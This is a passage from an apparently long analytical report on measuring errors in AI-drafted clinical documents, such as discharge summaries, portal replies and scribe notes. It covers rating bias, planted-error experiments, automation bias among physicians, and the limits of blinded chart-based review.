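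A rate of 3% would mean about 11 drafts with potential for severe harm among the unit's 384 discharges in ten weeks. The pilot cannot exclude this rate, even if we generously assume that the rated drafts were a random sample. Lowering the limit to one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 ratings, none of them indicating potential for severe harm. At the pilot's pace of discharges, the unit would need a year and a half to collect that many, even if every discharge were rated.

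Still assuming the 100 rated drafts were a random sample, the 12 with any potential for harm would give a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 20% for the true rate. This interval accounts for chance but not for bias from physicians choosing which drafts to rate. Collecting more ratings in the same way would narrow the interval without removing that bias.

One can also assume nothing at all about the 284 discharges without a rating. In the best case, physicians would have seen no potential for harm in any of them, and the rate for all discharges would be 12 of 384, or 3.1%. In the worst case, they would have seen some in every one:

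(12 + 284) / 384 = 77.1%.

The share of drafts that the physicians would have flagged must lie between these bounds. The worst case is hard to believe, since physicians used many of the unrated drafts, but the range shows how much the 12% depends on an assumption about missing ratings. The bounds are 74 percentage points apart because 74% of discharges had no rating, so only more ratings or further assumptions can narrow the range.

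A moderate assumption narrows the range considerably. If the unrated drafts were between half and three times as likely as the rated ones to have potential for harm, the rate for all 384 discharges would be between about 8% and 30%. Readers can redo the calculation with other limits. These ranges describe only the ratings the physicians would have given, so they don't cover errors the physicians would have overlooked.

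### Reweighting the ratings

Drafts that physicians used are overrepresented in the Stanford feedback, making up 88% of the ratings but only 57% of the discharges. Reweighting corrects this by counting each rated draft that a physician used as about 2.5 discharges and each rated draft that nobody used as almost 14.

The abstract does not divide the 12 drafts with potential for harm between used and unused ones. Suppose, purely for illustration, that physicians flagged 6 of the 88 used drafts (6.8%) and 6 of the 12 unused drafts (50%). Applying those rates to all discharges gives

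- used: 219 × 6/88 = 14.9 discharges
- unused: 165 × 6/12 = 82.5 discharges
- total: 97.4 of 384, or 25.4%.

The raw rate of 12% would then be less than half the reweighted rate. Dividing the same 12 drafts in other ways gives very different results.

| Flagged among 88 used drafts | Flagged among 12 unused drafts | Reweighted rate |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 7.8% |
| 11 | 1 | 10.7% |
| 6 | 6 | 25.4% |
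| 0 | 12 | 43.0% |

Reweighting assumes that the rated drafts resemble the unrated drafts of the same kind. For used drafts, it assumes that physicians were no more likely to send feedback on a bad draft than on a good one. For unused drafts, it assumes that the 12 with ratings were typical of all 165, which is doubtful if physicians mostly reported the alarming ones. In that case the 25.4% would be too high, but it would be too low if physicians tended to discard seriously wrong drafts without rating them.

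The small number of unused drafts is also a problem. With 6 of 12 flagged, the 95% confidence interval for the flag rate among unused drafts runs from about 21% to 79%. Even if the rate for used drafts were known exactly, the overall rate could be anywhere from about 13% to 38%. Also reweighting by length of stay or by physician might make the assumption more believable, but each group would then contain even fewer ratings.

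### Eleven physicians are not 100 independent judges

The calculations so far have treated each Stanford rating as independent evidence, but only 11 physicians took part in the pilot, and each had her own idea of what counts as harm. If one of them never considers an omission harmful, her tenth rating of "no harm" adds little to the first nine.

Statisticians measure this similarity with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if ratings by the same physician are no more alike than ratings by different physicians, and 1 if each physician always gives the same rating. With *n* ratings in all and *m* per physician, the effective sample size is roughly

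*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

If all 11 physicians rated equally often, each would have sent about nine ratings. The upper limit for severe ratings then depends heavily on ρ.

| ρ | Independent ratings that the 100 are worth | Approximate upper limit with no severe ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3% |
| 0.1 | 55 | 5% |
| 0.3 | 29 | 10% |
| 1 | 11 | 24% |

The last row is an extreme case, since real physicians vary their ratings. But a moderate correlation is plausible, and unequal participation would reduce the effective sample further. If feedback at Stanford was as lopsided as in San Francisco, a few physicians' standards could largely determine the result. The pilot also had no severe ratings, so its data can't be used to estimate ρ for severe harm.

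### What hospitals learned from incident reports

Hospitals relied on voluntary reports long before they used language models. Staff can file an incident report when a patient is harmed or nearly harmed, and researchers have compared these reports with independent reviews of patients' records.

Classen, Resar and colleagues (2011), in *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater*, examined 795 records from three US hospitals with well-established safety programs. Reviewers looked for triggers, such as an order to stop a drug or the use of an antidote, and then checked whether medical care had injured the patient. This method found 354 of the 393 adverse events in the study. Automated screening of discharge codes found 35, and voluntary reports found 4 (1%). The voluntary reports included none of the 22 events in the two most severe categories, the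 more severe of which was death.

All the researchers had ties to the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, which developed the trigger tool and partly funded the study. The three counts add up to exactly 393, so the team may have credited each event to only one method. If so, voluntary reports may also have captured some events credited to the other methods. But at one hospital, where a separate team reviewed the complete records, the voluntary system had identified none of the patients with an adverse event.

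*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), a report by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services, found a higher rate. Physicians had identified harm events in Medicare patients' records, and the investigators asked the hospitals whether their reporting systems had captured those events. The systems had captured 40 of 293, an estimated 14% (95% confidence interval 10.0% to 18.4%), including only 2 of the 18 that led to permanent disability or death.

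The hospitals' administrators thought that staff had left 62% of all events unreported because they did not consider them reportable. Another 25% were of a kind that staff usually report but had not reported this time. Staff had reported all five falls with injuries but none of the 24 cases in which a patient received too much intravenous fluid. Fluid overload develops gradually, so it is harder to recognize as an incident than a fall, which happens at a definite moment.

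A later report, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025), is somewhat more encouraging. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that 49% of 266 events were missing from the hospitals' systems and that investigators could not tell whether another 16% were there, which leaves 35% that hospitals had clearly captured. Part of the increase since 2012 may reflect a broader count, because the later figure includes other surveillance systems as well as incident reports.

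Voluntary feedback on drafts could easily have similar gaps. Physicians may report a misspelled drug name, which is obvious on the page, more readily than a missing diagnosis that another doctor will need in six months. Trends are also hard to interpret. Some administrators told HHS OIG that a rise in reports could mean more incidents or better reporting, and the same is true of a rise in complaints about a scribe.

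But the events in these studies had already harmed a patient, whereas feedback on a draft concerns text that the physician can still correct. A physician who has removed the error may see little left to report. However, reporting a machine's mistake is less awkward than reporting one's own or a colleague's, and the form may be much shorter. Feedback on drafts could therefore capture a larger or smaller share of problems than incident reports do.

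The Stanford pilot is also less like an incident reporting system than the San Francisco comment box is. Its feedback resembles a survey with many missing answers. An incident report records that something went wrong or could have, whereas 88 of the Stanford ratings were of drafts the physicians considered harmless.

Most importantly, reviewers in the incident studies had counted the harmful events independently, which made it possible to calculate a capture rate. Dai and colleagues had no such count of errors in the San Francisco notes. The 0.93% is the share of visits with a comment, not the share of errors that physicians reported. The finding that hospitals once captured about one harmful event in seven therefore doesn't justify multiplying the 390 comments by seven.

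## Experiments on what busy clinicians catch

Most reviews of drafts, like the San Francisco comments, lack an independent count of the errors, so a physician who corrects three errors may have found all of them or only three out of thirty.

Researchers can measure how often physicians miss errors by planting some in the drafts. If they plant 40 errors and physicians correct 24, the physicians missed 40%. Researchers can also use this rate to estimate how many mistakes the model made. If the same physicians correct 30 of the model's own mistakes, and they miss those as often as the planted ones, the drafts contained about 50 such mistakes (30 / 0.6). That assumption is the method's main weakness, because researchers have to plant errors clear-cut enough to score, and the model's own mistakes may be subtler. Some drafts also have to be correct, or a reviewer who flagged everything would get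 a perfect score.

Omissions are hard to plant in clinical notes. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tried to delete facts completely from consultation notes. Only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. Most of the others failed because the fact was still somewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. Of the facts the team mapped, 32% appeared in more than one place.

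### Four wrong replies to patients

*Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro et al., 2025, *npj Digital Medicine*) reports an experiment in which 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore–Washington area reviewed 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply that they could edit before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors. *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, in *Medical Economics*, describes them.

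| Error in the draft | What a physician needed in order to catch it |
|---|---|
| A misspelled drug name | A close reading of the draft |
| Outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination | Knowledge of the current guidance |
| No recognition of urgent signs of a possible blood clot | Recognition of the signs in the message |
| A child's diabetic ketoacidosis dismissed as a stomach bug | Recognition of the signs in the message |

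*Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*, PcMED Project's summary of a paper, reports that 20 physicians missed an average of two-thirds of the four errors in AI-generated responses to patients. Each error was missed by at least 13 of them, and one physician corrected all four.

The physicians did worst on ketoacidosis, which only five of them flagged. Ketoacidosis is a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood that occurs when the body lacks insulin. It can cause vomiting and stomach pain, so it could plausibly be mistaken for a stomach bug. If the other 15 physicians missed it, the overall average implies about 13 misses for each of the remaining errors. With only 20 physicians, a difference of two misses means little, because 13 misses out of 20 are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 43% to 82%.

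Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each draft that contained an error without editing it. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four physicians per draft must have edited the text and still sent the mistake.

Afterwards, 18 of the 20 physicians said they trusted the AI's performance, and 15 considered the drafts safe to use. All but one physician had sent at least one draft with an error in it, so at least 14 of those 15 had done so. The physicians' impression was more favorable than the measured result, as with the time savings at Stanford. They may have meant that the drafts were safe for a physician who checks them, and 14 of the 18 drafts had no planted error. But the result makes the favorable ratings from treating physicians at Stanford and Davis less reassuring.

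The experiment may exaggerate how many errors would reach patients, because a physician who ignores the AI draft and writes her own reply cannot pass on the draft's mistakes. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live pilots used relatively few of the AI-drafted replies.

More than one in five drafts in the experiment was wrong. Biro and colleagues, quoted in Medical Economics, suspect that the physicians became less vigilant because most drafts were fine. A physician who sees one dangerous draft in a hundred has even less reason to stay alert.

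### Wrong statements and missing ones

An omission should in theory be harder to notice than a wrong statement. When Mrs. Hale's physician reads "Restart apixaban in 4 days," she has a number to check. But the draft doesn't mention the lung nodule, so she has to think of it herself to notice that it's missing. In *For the record*, a review of research on AI scribes, O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) give the same reason why omissions may be particularly difficult to identify.

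Biro's experiment gives this theory little support. Two of the four wrong drafts omitted an urgently needed warning, and the other two contained a wrong word or wrong advice. Fox and colleagues report that the physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors.

But these omissions were unusually easy to find. The warning signs were in the patient's message, and a physician needed only general medical knowledge to see that the reply should have mentioned them. A fact missing from a discharge summary may be in a report from five days earlier that the physician has never opened. Results from two omissions in short replies cannot show how well physicians would notice that kind of omission.

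AI reviewers are far worse at detecting omissions than wrong statements. Fox and colleagues tested eight versions of an AI judge on pairs of notes that were identical except for one planted error, and measured how reliably the judge gave the flawed note the lower score. On this measure, 0.5 is chance. The judges reached 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was an added or altered statement, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission.

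They improved when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. This replaces the open question of whether anything is missing with questions that have definite answers. But the more sensitive of two such methods flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, and it also flagged 6.2% of the correct ones.

A physician could try the same approach by writing down, before she opens the draft, what the next doctor must know. That might help her remember the nodule, but it would use some of the time the draft is meant to save.

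### Three minutes for each hospital course

Small and colleagues ran an experiment at NYU Langone Health in New York that was closer to ward work than Biro's. They randomly selected 100 general medicine admissions lasting four to eight days. Each already had a hospital course written by the patient's own clinicians, and the team generated a second one with Epic's tool.

Ten residents edited both versions under the time limits described earlier. They were told to make each text complete, concise, cohesive and free of confabulations, meaning hallucinations and other false entries. Eight hospitalists then compared the edited versions, with two judging each pair, for a total of 200 comparisons.

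| Average per hospital course | AI text | Physician text |
|---|---|---|
| Words before editing | 282 | 226 |
| Share of the text edited | 31.5% | 44.8% |
| Characters changed | 617 | 782 |
| Characters added | 197 | 359 |
| Words after editing | 237 | 207 |

Residents edited a smaller percentage of the AI text partly because it was a quarter longer. The difference in the number of characters changed could be due to chance. But residents clearly added more to the physicians' text, which suggests that it had more gaps, and the hospitalists judged the edited AI text more complete.

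The hospitalists also found more confabulations in the AI text. On this measure, they preferred the edited physician text in 52 of the 200 comparisons (26%) and the AI text in 19 (9.5%). In most of the 52, they rated the physician text only slightly better. They attributed many of the AI's confabulations to awkward wording and events in the wrong order. The team did not assess whether any of the confabulations could have harmed a patient.

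Small and colleagues call this the first evidence that AI drafts may lead hurried clinicians to make more documentation errors than they do now. The experiment cannot show why, because the residents' miss rate is unknown. Suppose the AI texts began with ten confabulations and residents removed eight, while the physician texts began with two and residents removed one. The AI texts would end up with two confabulations and the physician texts with one, even though residents had caught a larger share of those in the AI texts. Adding known errors to both sets of texts would have shown whether the AI texts had more errors to begin with or residents checked them less well.

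A larger number of confabulations in the original AI text is a simpler explanation than automation bias, which the team lists as one possible cause. The residents did not know which text came from the model, so unless they guessed, they had no reason to trust it more.

The team acknowledges that the time limit may also have been too strict. O'Kane and colleagues report that clinicians in simulations of AI scribes took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note. The NYU residents had three minutes for a hospital stay that lasted nearly six days on average.

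### Why few edits can mean two things

Hospitals may be tempted to treat light editing as a sign of safety, because software can measure it for every draft without asking physicians to fill in a form. But the number of errors a physician corrects depends on two things:

corrections = errors in the draft × share the physician catches.

The number of corrections a physician makes doesn't show how many errors a draft contained. She makes two corrections if she catches both errors in one draft, and also if she catches a quarter of the eight errors in another and leaves six in the record. Edits for style make the count even less informative. Ranking the drafts in Biro's experiment by how little physicians changed them would have put the seven to nine unedited copies of each wrong draft at the top.

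Small and colleagues also tried to measure how much the editing changed the meaning of a text. They used a language model to represent each text as a set of numbers and compared the numbers before and after editing. By this measure, editing changed the meaning of the AI text by 2.4% and the meaning of the physician text by 4.9%.

The method detects differences of topic well. It would rate a note about pneumonia as closer to one about influenza than to one about a knee replacement. Changing Mrs. Hale's apixaban date from 4 days to 14 does not change the topic, so it would probably have little effect on the score. The team says it still needs to establish how much change is clinically significant.

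Light editing of AI drafts by physicians is reassuring only if someone also checks the signed text. If physicians change little and an independent reviewer finds few errors in what they signed, the drafts were probably good.

### Automation bias

A physician can miss an error because she is in a hurry, lacks the relevant knowledge, or trusts the machine too much. Only the last is automation bias. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. To demonstrate automation bias, an experiment has to show that the machine's output changed the physician's judgment.

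The review describes one such experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and only 19.8% when it was wrong. Wrong suggestions affected very experienced radiologists less, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

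Chatbots can mislead physicians in a similar way. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician.

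The researchers randomly assigned half the physicians to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Reviewers who did not know the assignments scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning. The group given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and the group given some flawed ones averaged 73.3%. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases were about 23 points lower.

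Both experiments compared wrong suggestions with correct ones, so they do not show that physicians would have done better without AI. Correct suggestions may have widened the gap by raising some scores above what the physicians could have achieved alone.

The chatbot trial also tested diagnosis, which is a different task from proofreading. A bad suggestion can mislead a physician who is still working out what is wrong with the patient. When she checks a draft discharge summary, she often knows the diagnosis already but may not compare the text with what she knows. Biro's ketoacidosis message involved both tasks, because physicians had to suspect ketoacidosis before they could see that the reply was wrong.

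A later trial suggests that warnings can reduce the problem. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians diagnosed six cases, and ChatGPT's recommendations for three of them contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating and a traffic light. The researchers derived the rating and traffic light from three other language models. Physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The others therefore probably knew enough to avoid some of their errors.

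A traffic light on discharge summaries would be riskier. AI judges are poor at finding omissions, so a summary that left out Mrs. Hale's nodule could easily get a green light, and her physician might then be less likely to look for what was missing.

### Dictated notes before and after review

Hospitals had to check machine-written text long before language models could summarize a chart. Speech recognition software transcribed physicians' dictation, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the physician reviewed and signed it. Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, compared all three versions of 217 notes with the original recordings, which let them identify errors without planting any.

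| Version | Notes with a clinically significant error (of 217) | Clinically significant errors in all |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition software | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the physician signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

Transcriptionists accounted for most of the fall from 63.6% to 7.8%, which O'Kane and colleagues cite in a passage on how clinicians edit and approve AI drafts. Transcriptionists reduced the number of clinically significant errors by 427, and physicians then reduced it by another 20, about half of what remained. An AI draft usually goes straight to the clinician, so the physicians' result is more relevant. It may understate what physicians can do, because the transcriptionists had presumably already fixed the most obvious mistakes.

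The physicians seem to have concentrated on clinically significant errors, since they removed only about a quarter of the others. But some can hardly have read their notes, because 16 signed notes (7.4%) still contained the question marks and blanks that transcriptionists had left for physicians to fill in where words were inaudible. In three of these notes, the missing word was clinically significant.

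Unlike the participants in the other experiments, these physicians were reviewing notes about their own patients. They added information to 59 notes (27.2%) before signing. Zhou and colleagues measured errors against the dictation, so their error count doesn't capture the benefit of physicians adding something they had forgotten to dictate.

Speech recognition also makes different mistakes from a language model. In one signed note, "groin mass" had become "grown mass," which a reader can recognize as odd without knowing the patient. The same reader would see nothing odd in a cardiology appointment that a language model had invented.

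### Testing physicians on their own patients

The physicians in Biro's study and in the chatbot trials worked on simulated cases. The NYU residents edited text about real patients, but they did not know those patients and had little time for chart review. Subramanian and Rosner (2025), in *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries*, suggest that both factors may have limited the residents' ability to detect subtle errors. These experiments provide evidence about time pressure and trust, but not about how much a physician gains from knowing the patient.

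How much knowing the patient helps probably depends on the error. Mrs. Hale's physician decided on the 14-day wait the evening before, so she might notice the wrong date at once, while a stranger would have to look it up. But knowing the patient could make some omissions harder to see, because a physician who remembers the whole stay may fill in a gap from memory.

No published study appears to have planted errors in drafts about clinicians' own patients. The ethical obstacle is that a planted error would endanger a real patient if the physician missed it. At the miss rate in Biro's experiment, about 67 of every 100 planted errors would remain in the signed documents. Researchers could have a second person check every document before anyone acts on it, but this could delay care, and the second person might also miss errors. Researchers would also have to decide what to tell the physicians,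 who would probably check more carefully than usual if they knew that some drafts contained planted errors.

A safer experiment would use copies that never enter the medical record, as Small and colleagues did while developing their prompt. Researchers could plant errors in the copies and give each one to the physician who treated the patient and to a colleague who did not, with the same few minutes to edit it. The difference between their miss rates would show how much knowing the patient helps. Both physicians might miss more errors than they would on the ward, because they might read less carefully when nobody will act on the text.

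Researchers could also avoid planting errors by comparing drafts and signed notes with a recording, as Zhou and colleagues did. This would work for AI scribes but not for hospital courses, because nobody records a whole hospital stay.

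## Blinded review of completed cases

After a patient has gone home, reviewers can check a draft against all the notes staff wrote during the hospital stay. Researchers can also pick cases at random and show reviewers a physician's text beside the model's without revealing which is which.

### Two summaries of the same stay

Williams, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, conducted a blinded review of completed cases at the University of California, San Francisco. They compared only the narrative section of discharge summaries, which describes how the patient fell ill and the hospital course. Physicians had written one narrative for each stay as part of normal care, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote another.

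The team considered stays from 2019 to 2022 that lasted three to six days, involved no transfer between specialties and ended with the patient leaving alive. It excluded stays whose notes were too long for the version of GPT-4 available when the study began, then drew 100 at random from the remaining 6,189. The model received all the notes from each stay except those about the discharge, and the reviewers checked both narratives against the same notes.

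Random selection avoids the main weakness of Stanford's feedback, because no physician could decide which drafts to rate. But the results apply only to fairly short stays and charts. Reading every note makes this kind of review thorough but takes time, which is partly why the team set the limit of six days, and that limit excluded the hardest cases.

The 22 reviewers were all attending physicians, who are fully trained and responsible for patients' care. Fourteen were hospitalists. The other eight were doctors who would typically receive discharge summaries. Three were primary care physicians, and five worked in skilled nursing facilities, which take patients who still need nursing after they leave the hospital. For each stay, two hospitalists independently looked for errors in both narratives and scored their potential harm on the scale from 0 to 7. The two hospitalists and two of the other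 eight physicians also rated the quality of the writing. Eight reviewers needed retraining on how to classify errors before they could start.

A third person then merged the two hospitalists' lists. If both had reported an error, it counted once, with the average of their harm scores. Errors that only one had reported stayed on the list.

| Average per narrative | AI | Physician |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracies | 0.93 | 0.65 |
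| Omissions | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Hallucinations | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| All errors | 2.91 | 1.82 |
| Overall quality (1 to 5) | 3.67 | 3.77 |
| Comprehensiveness (1 to 5) | 3.72 | 4.13 |
| Concision (1 to 5) | 4.01 | 3.70 |
| Coherence (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.01 |
| Potential harm of the whole narrative (0 to 7) | 0.84 | 0.36 |

The differences in hallucinations and overall quality could be due to chance, and reviewers showed no clear preference for either kind of narrative.

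The AI made nearly three errors per narrative, which is less alarming given that physicians made almost two. The AI's harm score of 0.84 is below the level of inconvenience, but it is less reassuring given that the physicians' score was less than half as high.

Omissions account for most of the difference in errors. Per 100 narratives, the AI made 109 more errors than the physicians, including 89 more omissions. Its narratives were also more concise, and a shorter text usually leaves more out. A prompt that asked for more detail might reduce the omissions, but the receiving doctors might not welcome the added detail. Primary care physicians rated the AI narratives higher than the physicians' narratives for concision (3.51 versus 3.07), as did the nursing-facility physicians (4.18 versus 3.62). Both groups, like the hospitalists, found the AI narratives less comprehensive.

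However, only the hospitalists looked for errors and scored harm. The study therefore shows how much the receiving doctors liked the narratives, but not whether they would have considered the same omissions dangerous.

### What blinding and a second reviewer add

The San Francisco reviewers were not told which narratives physicians had written, but they may sometimes have guessed correctly, because the physicians' narratives had more abbreviations and more blacked-out identifying details. Asking reviewers to guess who wrote each narrative would have shown how well the blinding worked, since reviewers with no clues would be right about half the time.

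A Spanish study shows why unblinded ratings are hard to interpret. Velásquez-Villegas, Alonso Solís and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports*, had ten primary care physicians rate 120 pairs of discharge reports. In each pair, the responsible physician wrote one report and a tool based on GPT-4.1 produced the other. Every report carried a label stating its origin. The AI reports averaged 8.14 out of 10 and the physicians' reports 7.30. The difference may be a real advantage, since the model was newer and the hospital and rating form were different, or it may reflect the raters' expectations. The researchers acknowledge that they could have hidden the labels.

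The physicians' reports were better on allergies, scoring 2.69 out of 3 compared with the AI's 2.46. The AI tended to use stock phrases that left unclear whether anyone had confirmed that the patient had no allergies. This kind of weakness does not show in an overall score, but it could matter more to a patient than a well-organized list of diagnoses.

Only one physician rated each Spanish case, so Velásquez-Villegas and colleagues could not measure agreement between raters. With two independent reviewers, researchers can also estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose one reviewer finds six errors in a narrative and the other finds five, three of which are the same. The second reviewer found half of the six errors the first one found. If she also found half of all the errors, her five mean there were ten. The two reviewers together found eight, so they missed about two. This estimate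 is too low if some errors are hard for everybody to see, as subtle omissions may be.

### Harm scores for errors and for whole narratives

The average error had almost the same potential for harm in both kinds of narrative, 1.35 in the AI's and 1.34 in the physicians'. The AI narratives as a whole scored higher for potential harm, probably because they contained more errors.

Six errors in the AI narratives and five in the physicians' narratives scored 4 (potential for permanent harm) or higher. Ten of these 11 were omissions, which is worrying for hospitals that rely on the treating clinician to notice what a draft leaves out.

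Only one AI narrative, and none of the physicians', received an overall score of 4 or higher. This is odd, because a narrative should be at least as dangerous as its worst error. Averaging may explain the discrepancy. Suppose one hospitalist notices a missing diagnosis and scores both the omission and the narrative at 5, while the other overlooks it and gives the narrative a 0. The error keeps its score of 5, but the narrative averages 2.5. If the team averaged the overall scores this way, those scores understate the danger whenever one reviewer misses something serious.

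The sample is also too small to compare the rates of rare dangers. Finding one dangerous narrative in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5.4%, and finding none is compatible with a rate of up to about 3.6%. The AI could therefore be more dangerous than physicians in this respect, equally dangerous, or less dangerous.

### Errors in emergency department summaries

The emergency department study by Williams and colleagues, which had the same first author, gave the models an easier task. Each summary covered one note, and the notes had a median length of about 800 words. Reviewers checked ten parts of each summary separately, so the results show which parts contained errors.

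| Error | GPT-4 summaries with at least one | GPT-3.5 summaries with at least one | Where GPT-4 made it most often | Mean potential harm (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 10% | 36% | Plan | 0.70 |
| Hallucination | 42% | 64% | Plan and other events of the visit | 0.42 |
| Omission | 47% | 50% | Physical examination, then history of the complaint | 0.67 |

A physician short of time could use this pattern to check the plan for false statements and the examination for omissions. But the study included no summaries written by physicians, so it cannot show whether a physician would have left out fewer findings when summarizing the same note.

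Only 33 of GPT-4's 100 summaries had no errors. The number rose to 47 when the team excluded guesses at blacked-out text and advice GPT-4 had added about follow-up or returning to the hospital. The most harmful error, the false stroke-related diagnosis in a patient with migraine, was a guess at blacked-out text. The next two most harmful errors, both scored 4, were omissions unrelated to blacked-out text. One summary failed to mention that staff had activated the hospital's emergency stroke procedure, and another left out the pressure measured in a patient's eye.

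The harm scores are the weakest part of the study. They were not part of the original plan. Nobody scored the errors a second time, so the result depends on one physician's judgment of how dangerous each error was.

Before discussing their differences, the reviewers agreed 95.8% of the time on inaccuracies, 93.6% on hallucinations and 91.9% on omissions. These percentages appear to refer to single parts of a summary, and most parts had no error, so the reviewers could agree often just by both leaving a part unmarked. GPT-4 left something out of roughly 6% of parts. Two reviewers who each marked a random 6% as having an omission would agree on about 89%, only slightly below the 91.9% reported. Williams and colleagues attribute the lower agreement on omissions to clinicians' different preferences about what a summary should include.

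### AI scribes and human note-takers

In a Veterans Health Administration study led by Ashok Reddy, clinicians and AI scribes wrote notes from the same recordings of five primary care visits, with trained actors as the patients. The visits dealt with back pain, chest pain, a new diabetes diagnosis, medication and heart failure. According to Federal Practitioner, 11 AI scribes and three clinicians wrote notes for each visit, and six raters scored them. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) gives totals of 18 clinicians and 30 raters, who did not know who or what had written each note. Three clinicians per visit would make only 15, so one of these counts may be imprecise.

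The raters used a 50-point scale with ten aspects of quality, including accuracy, thoroughness and organization. The human notes scored higher on all five visits and on all ten aspects. The gap was largest for back pain, where the human notes averaged 43.8 points and the AI notes 20.3.

This is a fair test of turning speech into a note, because the clinicians could not draw on anything they had seen in the room, but it is less informative about what causes the errors. NEJM Clinician reports that two recordings had accented speech, one had background noise, and in one the patient and clinician wore masks. The gap was wider for the recordings with noise and masks, but there was only one recording of each, so the medical problem could have been responsible instead.

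The average score across 11 scribes is also a poor guide to any one of them. A hospital cannot look up the scribe it uses, because the researchers' contracts prevented them from interpreting results for specific vendors. A low quality score is also different from a high harm score. A badly organized note may contain nothing dangerous, and a single wrong dose may lower a good note's score by only a point or two.

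A smaller comparison had the opposite result. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 18 AI notes averaged 37.06 out of 40, compared with 34.6 for clinicians' notes on the same appointments. The AI notes were more thorough and better organized but slightly less accurate.

The two studies used different scribes and rating scales, but the human-written notes used for comparison may also explain part of the contrast. The Veterans Health Administration's note-takers worked outside a clinic, with no patients to examine or keep waiting. The clinicians in the smaller study wrote their notes during ordinary practice. A hospital that wants to know whether a scribe would improve its records needs a comparison with notes from ordinary practice, because the scribe would replace its own hurried notes. Notes written with more time are a better guide to what the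 scribe could still improve.

### A draft that matches the chart

Suppose Mrs. Hale also takes amlodipine for high blood pressure. Her family doctor halved the dose from 10 mg to 5 mg last month because she was getting dizzy. The doctor who admits her copies an old medication list that still has 10 mg, and every daily note repeats that dose. The team stops the drug while she is bleeding. On the morning of her discharge, her physician calls the pharmacy, learns the correct dose and writes "resume amlodipine 5 mg" in the discharge summary. The model wrote its draft from the notes the night before, and the draft recommends 10 mg.

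Two blinded reviewers compare the texts with the chart. They find 10 mg in five notes and 5 mg in none, so they mark the draft as correct and the physician's summary as inaccurate. They may even give the physician's version a harm score, reasoning that too low a dose would leave her blood pressure untreated. But the draft could make her faint, and the physician has prevented that.

Adding reviewers would not help, because ten careful people reading the same chart would reach the same wrong verdict, and their agreement would make it look more trustworthy. Reviewers could correct it by checking the pharmacy's record or by asking Mrs. Hale or her physician, but the review does not include any of these sources.

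The San Francisco results may contain errors of this kind. Reviewers found 31 hallucinations in the 100 physician narratives and 23 in the AI narratives, even though language models are known to invent things. The team suggests that some of the physicians' statements may have been new information missing from the earlier notes, or that physicians may have misremembered events. The chart does not show which explanation is right, and the reviewers' reference notes excluded the discharge notes, where late information was most likely to appear.

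The chart standard therefore favors the model in two ways. Reviewers may mark a physician's true but uncharted fact as an error, and they don't count it as an omission when the model leaves that fact out. If 15 of the 31 statements marked as physician hallucinations were true, the physicians' average would fall from 1.82 errors per narrative to 1.67, and the AI narratives would have some uncounted omissions. The model's disadvantage could then be larger than the published figures show.

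Scribe studies have a similar problem with examination findings that the clinician does not say aloud. When reviewers check a note only against the recording, they cannot count those findings as missing.

### Knowing how the case turned out

Reviewers of completed cases may know something the writer could not have known. Leaving Mrs. Hale's lung nodule out of the summary will seem unforgivable if it turns out to be cancer, but may seem minor if it turns out to be a harmless scar.

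Psychologists distinguish hindsight bias in the narrow sense, which makes an outcome seem more predictable than it was, from outcome bias, which makes a decision seem better or worse because of how it turned out. Baron and Hershey (1988) gave people descriptions of medical decisions and gambles, including all the information the decision-maker had. Participants rated the decision-maker's thinking as better when the outcome was good. Those who were asked said that outcomes should not affect such ratings, even though outcomes had affected theirs.

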